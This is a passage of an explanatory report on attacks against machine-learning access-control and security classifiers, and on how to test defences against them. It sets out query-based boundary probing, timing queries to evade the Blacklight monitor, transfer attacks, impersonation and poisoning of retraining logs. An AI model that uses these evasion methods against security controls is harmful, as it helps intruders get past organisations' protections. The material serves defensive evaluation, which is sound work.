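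Removing only the attributes that an attacker edits directly isn't enough. When Li did this, the rate still fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point under attack, because some of the remaining attributes were calculated from the removed ones, such as a rate calculated from a count and a duration. Similarly, an attacker could still manipulate an access model that ignores the number of logins if it uses the average number per week. Li finds such attributes by making random changes and checking which other values change, but this can miss a connection that appears only for unusual values. An organisation that knows how its attributes are calculated can trace the connections directly.

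## Attackers who adapt to the restrictions

An adaptive attacker can switch to unprotected attributes, learn from the system's answers, use another person's identity, or influence the next version of the model. A restriction that stopped every attempt in a test may be much less effective against such an attacker.

Few studies attack learned access control itself. Nobi's white-box attack still succeeded on 75% and 79% of inputs under the accessibility constraint, and Balogun and colleagues found general vulnerabilities to black-box attackers. Martínez Llamas, Van Hoof and colleagues also studied the subject in *Adversarial robustness of machine learning-based access control*, a 2025 paper in the proceedings of the ARES security conference. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati cite it as showing that these systems are vulnerable. The measurements below come from other models, mainly image classifiers,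 phishing filters and detectors of malicious network traffic. A study of hospital records is the closest to access control.

### Learning the boundary from answers

In a query attack, the attacker submits a record, alters it based on the answer and submits it again. Score-based attacks use the probability that the model returns, while decision-based attacks use only the grant or refusal.

A requester can learn much more about a model from its scores than from its decisions. Suppose the earlier model, with the score −2 + 3·role + 1.5·expertise + 1·login activity, reported the score with every refusal. A requester who sees −1.6, raises expertise from 0.2 to 0.4 and then sees −1.3 can calculate that the weight of expertise is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. With one such comparison for each attribute, the requester can work out the whole model. If the system refused both requests without reporting scores, the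 requester would learn only that both records score 0 or less.

A refusal that gives no reason slows the attacker but does not stop them. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so k answers distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them. Seven answers are enough to find the lowest of 100 expertise levels that gets access. The system also can't hide its decision, because the requester either gets the file or doesn't. Leaving out the reason also hurts honest users, who no longer learn which outdated record to correct.

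Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, give some idea of how much it helps to hide the score. They attacked models that classify web addresses and network traffic, and measured the results with a robustness index:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

Here ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any attribute, and accuracy(ε) is the share of records that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The index is the average accuracy over all attack sizes up to the maximum, so a higher value is better for the defender. The table shows the results for XGBoost, a widely used boosted tree ensemble. The attacker who saw scores used Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. The attacker who saw only decisions used HopSkipJump, which searches for the boundary between the two decisions.

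| Data | Attributes | RI when the attacker sees scores | RI when the attacker sees only decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 48 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 43 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 83 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Traffic of connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) | 10 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The attacker who saw only decisions did much worse with 43 or more attributes, but there was little difference with 10. The systems in Nobi's experiment had 16 and 20 attributes, and a requester can usually change only some of them. Returning only decisions may therefore protect an access control system less than the larger data sets suggest. The two attacks also had different query budgets, and HopSkipJump might have done better with more queries.

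#### Limits on queries

Sign-in pages lock an account after several wrong passwords. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that models should have similar protection, because most published attacks assume that nobody notices the attacker's queries. In the paper's tests, Square Attack succeeded in all 100 trials against an adversarially trained image classifier, using 72 queries on average. If an access system allowed five refused requests a day, 72 queries would take about two weeks.

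They then added Blacklight, a monitor that raises an alarm when a new query closely resembles one of the last 50. The attack succeeded before detection in 13 of 100 trials. When the attacker inserted 35 rounds of harmless queries after each round of the attack, the success rate rose to about a quarter, and with longer gaps it approached 100%. The gaps slow the attack, and an attacker who underestimates how many queries the monitor stores will set off the alarm.

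An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts, so the monitor has to compare queries from all users. Eykholt and colleagues checked whether this would cause false alarms and found none among 10,000 small images, 4,890 voice commands and 117,577 photographs of landmarks. Access requests would probably be harder to monitor this way. Two photographs of the same tower differ in thousands of pixels, but twenty sales representatives who open the same price list may have identical records, so an alarm based on similarity alone would cause frequent false alarms. Changes to attributes between refusals are a more useful warning sign, because few honest users edit their skills profile several times in an afternoon and request the same payroll file after each edit.

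Some attacks try to make fewer suspicious-looking queries. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the stealthiest versions still need a few hundred, which they consider plenty to alert a defender. That many refusals would probably be noticed inside a company, but the figure comes from models with many inputs. If a requester can change only two attributes with ten values each, there are 100 records to try, and the attacker can stop as soon as one is granted access.

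#### Copies of the model

A transfer attack needs fewer suspicious queries. The attacker collects examples of the system's decisions, trains their own model on them, attacks that copy and submits only the altered records that worked on it. This is possible because models trained on similar decisions often make similar mistakes. The examples can be ordinary requests, so the attacker may never reach a limit on refused requests.

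Eykholt and colleagues describe two cases that show how little access to a model an attacker may need. The email security company Proofpoint put its model's scores in the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails, collected the scores, trained a copy of the model on them and used it to design messages that got past the original. Kaspersky researchers attacked their own company's malware detector, which returned only a yes or no, and a copy trained on those answers was still good enough for the attack. An employee may be able to collect examples for copying an access control model without querying it, because colleagues generally know who can open which folder.

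A defence that resists attacks transferred from other models can still be weak against attacks aimed directly at it. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) compares defences for models that detect network intrusions. An ensemble of adversarially trained tree models gave the best combination of accuracy and resistance, but it was tested only against transferred attacks. An attacker who could query the ensemble directly might do better.

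If the defender has verified a denial over the whole reachable set, an attacker cannot overturn it even with a perfect copy of the model. For other denials, terse answers and query limits mainly give someone more time to notice the attack.

### Copying a legitimate user

The reachable set describes what a requester can do with their own record. An attacker who can sign in as someone else can start from that person's record instead. If the attacker can impersonate everyone in a group A, the reachable set becomes

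R(A) = the union of R(x) for every record x in A

A proof that Heidi cannot gain access starting from her own record does not cover the payroll clerk's record, even if no attribute can be changed.

Risk-based sign-in tries to stop a thief who has only a stolen password. The service compares the device, browser, network address, location and time with the owner's earlier sign-ins, and asks for further proof of identity if too much has changed. For example, a new device might add 40 points of risk, a new country 30 and an unusual hour 10, with further proof required at 50. A thief who signs in from abroad at night with a new laptop scores 80, but one who has copied the profile of the owner's device and connects through the owner's city during office hours scores 0.

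Consistency constraints can't stop this, just as they couldn't stop Heidi from copying a real contractor's record. Training the model to rely less on device and location doesn't solve the problem either, since the role, department and clearance come with the stolen account. The system has to require something that the thief can't copy along with the profile. For example, a device can hold a secret key in its hardware and use it to sign a new message at every login. A thief who copies the browser settings doesn't get the key, but one who takes over the device can still use the key.

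Eykholt and colleagues describe a case from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, in which two fraudsters deceived a Chinese tax service that identified people by their faces. In 2018, the fraudsters used high-definition photographs and a deepfake app to create lifelike images, which a modified phone sent to the face recognition program in place of the camera's picture. The service also tested whether a live person was present, but that test relied on the same picture. The fraudsters could apparently try as often as they liked without penalty. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices through a shell company.

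#### Imitating ordinary work

An insider may be able to hide an improper request among proper ones. In *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (2023), Xu, Hao and colleagues studied a model that flags unusual requests in a hospital's access log for review. Their attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants one patient's record and, without falsifying any log entries, opens other records so that the whole pattern looks normal.

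With access to the model's internals and the complete log, the attacker hid the target request in 77% of cases and the covering requests in all of them. With only part of the log, the attacker still hid the target request in 70% of cases, but hid the covering requests in only 25%.

Eykholt and colleagues doubt that a real doctor could do this. They define partial knowledge as 30% of a week's log of about 82,500 requests, or 24,749. They estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 requests in a week. This assumes one request per patient, but even ten would leave the doctor far short. Someone in the IT department might know the whole log, but could probably bypass the detector altogether. The attack is still a warning for access systems that count past behaviour in a requester's favour.

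### Changing what the model learns

An organisation that wants its model to keep up with new jobs and projects will retrain it on recent logs. An attacker can then try to change the model through those logs. This attack, called poisoning, does not require changing any frozen attribute.

Suppose the log contains 40 requests from sales staff for payroll documents, all refused. Over the next few months, 60 misleading grants for the same combination enter the log, perhaps because someone labelled harmless documents as payroll documents or a careless manager approved exceptions. If the retrained model follows the proportions in the log, it gives such a request a grant probability of 60/100, or 0.60, and the engine opens the payroll file. The requester's department attribute is still "sales", and the signature on it is still valid.

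A check of the reachable set does not reveal the problem by itself, because it tests whether a requester can overturn a denial, and the poisoned model no longer denies this request. The defender needs something outside the log for comparison, such as the shield's deny list. It also helps to run the old and new models on the same requests and have someone review each combination that only the new model grants. In the example, the reviewer would see that sales staff had gained access to payroll documents.

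Mined rules can have a similar weakness. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also studied hybrid systems, in which rules mined from logs decide the requests they cover and a model decides the rest. If a share of the recorded decisions is wrong, a correct rule will appear to have exceptions. They proved that a mining program that tolerates too few exceptions discards correct rules, and is more likely to discard a rule that covers more records. They considered accidental errors, but an attacker could cause the same errors deliberately. If the program requires 90% accuracy, it keeps a rule that covers 200 recorded requests when 20 of them are false exceptions, but discards it when there are 21. If no other rule covers those requests, the model then decides them, and the same false records may have influenced the model too.

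The most direct defence is to train only on decisions that a responsible person has confirmed. Otherwise, the model can learn from its own false permits and grant more of them. Defenders can also filter out suspicious training records, but Eykholt and colleagues warn that this can reduce accuracy for small groups. For example, the records of a three-person department with unusual but proper access may look like a poisoning attempt.

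#### Removing bad records afterwards

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training records from a trained model. Martínez Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen (2025), in *Certified unlearning for a trustworthy machine learning-based access control administration*, apply it to learned access control, where the model complements handwritten policies. Administrators can't correct a trained model by editing a single rule, as they can with a handwritten policy. The researchers tested exact and approximate unlearning on real-world data and found it effective for reverting to an earlier policy and for correcting vulnerabilities that appear while the model is in use.

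Exact unlearning gives the same result as training again without the unwanted records. A faster way to do this is to divide the records among several models that vote, and retrain only the models that received an unwanted record. With 20 models, removing one record means retraining one model. But if an attacker has scattered 60 records at random, about 19 of the 20 models will have been trained on at least one of them, so the method saves little work.

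Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. A certificate limits how far the result can differ from proper retraining. In a common form, for every set S of possible models,

e^(−η) ≤ P(unlearned model is in S) / P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^η

A smaller η gives a stronger guarantee. At η = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.11, so someone who examined the finished model could hardly tell whether it had ever been trained on the deleted records.

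The certificate compares the model with one trained on the remaining records, so it does not help if some of those records are also bad. If investigators find only 15 of the 60 misleading grants in the example, 45 grants remain against 40 refusals. Even perfect unlearning then leaves a grant probability of 0.53, and the engine still opens the file. To bring the probability below 0.5, investigators have to remove at least 21 of the misleading grants, as well as any later grants that the poisoned model added to the log.

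The defender must find the poisoned records before unlearning them. Eykholt and colleagues point to 2022 work by Shan and colleagues that traces an incident back to the poisoned training data. Unlearning also changes the model, so the defender has to check the reachable set again. It can't retrieve a payroll file that someone has already copied.

### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

In Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing test, XGBoost classified 98.1% of the addresses correctly without any attack. Its robustness index was 0.980 under one attack and 0.362 under another, although both attacks targeted the same model and had the same limit on changes to each attribute. Testing only the first attack would have made the model seem almost impossible to deceive.

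That attack, ZOO, works without the model's internals. It estimates the gradient by changing one attribute slightly and measuring the effect:

ĝⱼ = (loss(x + δeⱼ) − loss(x)) / δ

Here eⱼ selects attribute j, and δ is a small number. This estimate works for a smooth model, but a tree ensemble gives the same score everywhere between two thresholds. Suppose a tree tests whether expertise is above 0.6, and the requester's value is 0.5. Raising it to 0.501 doesn't change the score, so ZOO estimates a gradient of zero, even though raising it to 0.61 would lead to a grant. Square Attack, the second attack, tries larger random changes and can cross the threshold by chance.

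Raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not help ZOO. Rajhans and Khawarev found that the index stayed at 0.920 for the phishing records in that test. A common way to check an attack is to give it more queries until its success rate stops rising, but here the rate was flat from the start because the attack had no information to work with. The gap between the two attacks was also consistent across training runs, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on each of the four data sets over five runs with different random seeds.

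Testing with a weak attack can even rank defences in the wrong order. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on phishing records altered by Square Attack, which raised its index under that attack from 0.372 to 0.755 but lowered its index under ZOO from 0.977 to 0.928. A tester who used only ZOO would have rejected the retraining as harmful. The same procedure lowered a random forest's index under Square Attack from 0.769 to 0.720, so a defence that helps one model needs to be tested again on another.

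Testing a model with the same attack used to train it overstates its robustness. *CARE* (2024), a study of security classifiers, reports that simple adversarial training raised the share of attacks stopped to over 95%, but that the trained models could resist only a single attack method. It also found that combining several models did not guarantee robustness.

Attack settings matter for neural networks too. On the UNSW-NB15 traffic data, Rajhans and Khawarev ran a standard ten-step gradient attack at five step sizes. The network's index ranged from 0.776 with the smallest steps to 0.674 with the largest. A simpler attack that takes one large step gave 0.713, so the ten-step attack was weaker at its usual setting. They attribute this to the way the attack cuts off changes beyond the permitted limit. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move an attribute by at most 0.10, while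 the test allowed up to 0.30.

The lower figure of 0.362 is not a reliable measure of real risk either, so a defender could not use either figure to tell how many phishing sites would get through. Rajhans and Khawarev changed each attribute independently and did not check whether the resulting record could exist. Most of the phishing attributes have only two or three possible values, yet the attacks could shift each one by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The resulting records may be impossible, like the fractional departments discussed earlier, and can make the model look weaker than it is.

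Explanations of individual decisions do not make up for a poor test. Administrators may use SHAP values, which estimate how much each attribute contributed to a score, to spot a manipulated request. The ZOO attack's changes hardly affected XGBoost's decisions but shifted these values considerably, so an administrator could investigate the wrong attribute even when the decision is right.

### How to test a restriction

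A useful test has to give the attacker the knowledge and freedom that a real one could have, without giving them records that could not exist. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* judges published attacks by eight criteria, which include feasibility, plausibility, transferability and awareness of the defence. For a learned access control system, a test could proceed as follows:

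1. List what each kind of requester can change, starting with the raw records and not with the model's inputs. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2025) does this for card fraud, where a change to one payment also changes the totals that a program computes from a series of payments. In an access system, one additional login changes the daily count, the weekly average and the date of the last visit.
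2. Tell the attacker which restriction is in force and how it works, and remove any penalty that exists only in the attack program. If the restriction is a cap, the attack should start at the cap.
3. Run the model on every reachable record if there are few enough.
4. If there are too many records and a verification tool can't settle the question either, run several attacks that work in different ways. For tree ensembles, these should include one that does not estimate gradients. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend Square Attack as the main test.
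5. Vary the step sizes and the number of queries, and publish all the results. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), for instance, compares groups of attacks at budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.
6. Count an attempt as successful only if the altered record is valid and a refusal has become a grant. Report the false denials that the restriction causes alongside the success rate.
7. Repeat the test after every retraining, and include a trial in which some of the new log entries are misleading.

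Evaluators who run several attacks should combine the results for each request before calculating a success rate, and count a request as withstanding the test only if every attack on it failed. If one attack succeeds on 40 of 100 refused requests and another succeeds on a different 40, their average success rate is 40%, but an attacker who can try both gets 80 requests granted.

Organisations should also run such tests before they deploy a model. *FEVA-ICS* (2026) makes this case for intrusion detectors in industrial plants, where altered inputs must stay physically plausible to be a real threat.

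Eykholt and colleagues object to part of this approach, arguing that researchers demand near-perfect defences against an attacker with unlimited access to an isolated model, yet accept attacks that would be very hard to carry out on a real system. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolbox either filter the model's inputs or change how the model performs, and none relies on the surrounding system. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. They also cite a study of real phishing pages in which the few attempts to evade the detector used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than any published attack algorithm.

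The objection is reasonable for query limits, sign-in checks and audits, which can stop an attack long before the model makes a mistake. It is weaker for an insider who already has an account, knows the organisation's procedures and can try again next month. A defender can report two results, one for the model alone against an attacker who knows everything about it, and one for the whole system with its monitoring. In the second test, the attacker should also know how the monitoring works, because an attacker who knows how long a monitor keeps its records can wait for that period to pass, as with Blacklight.
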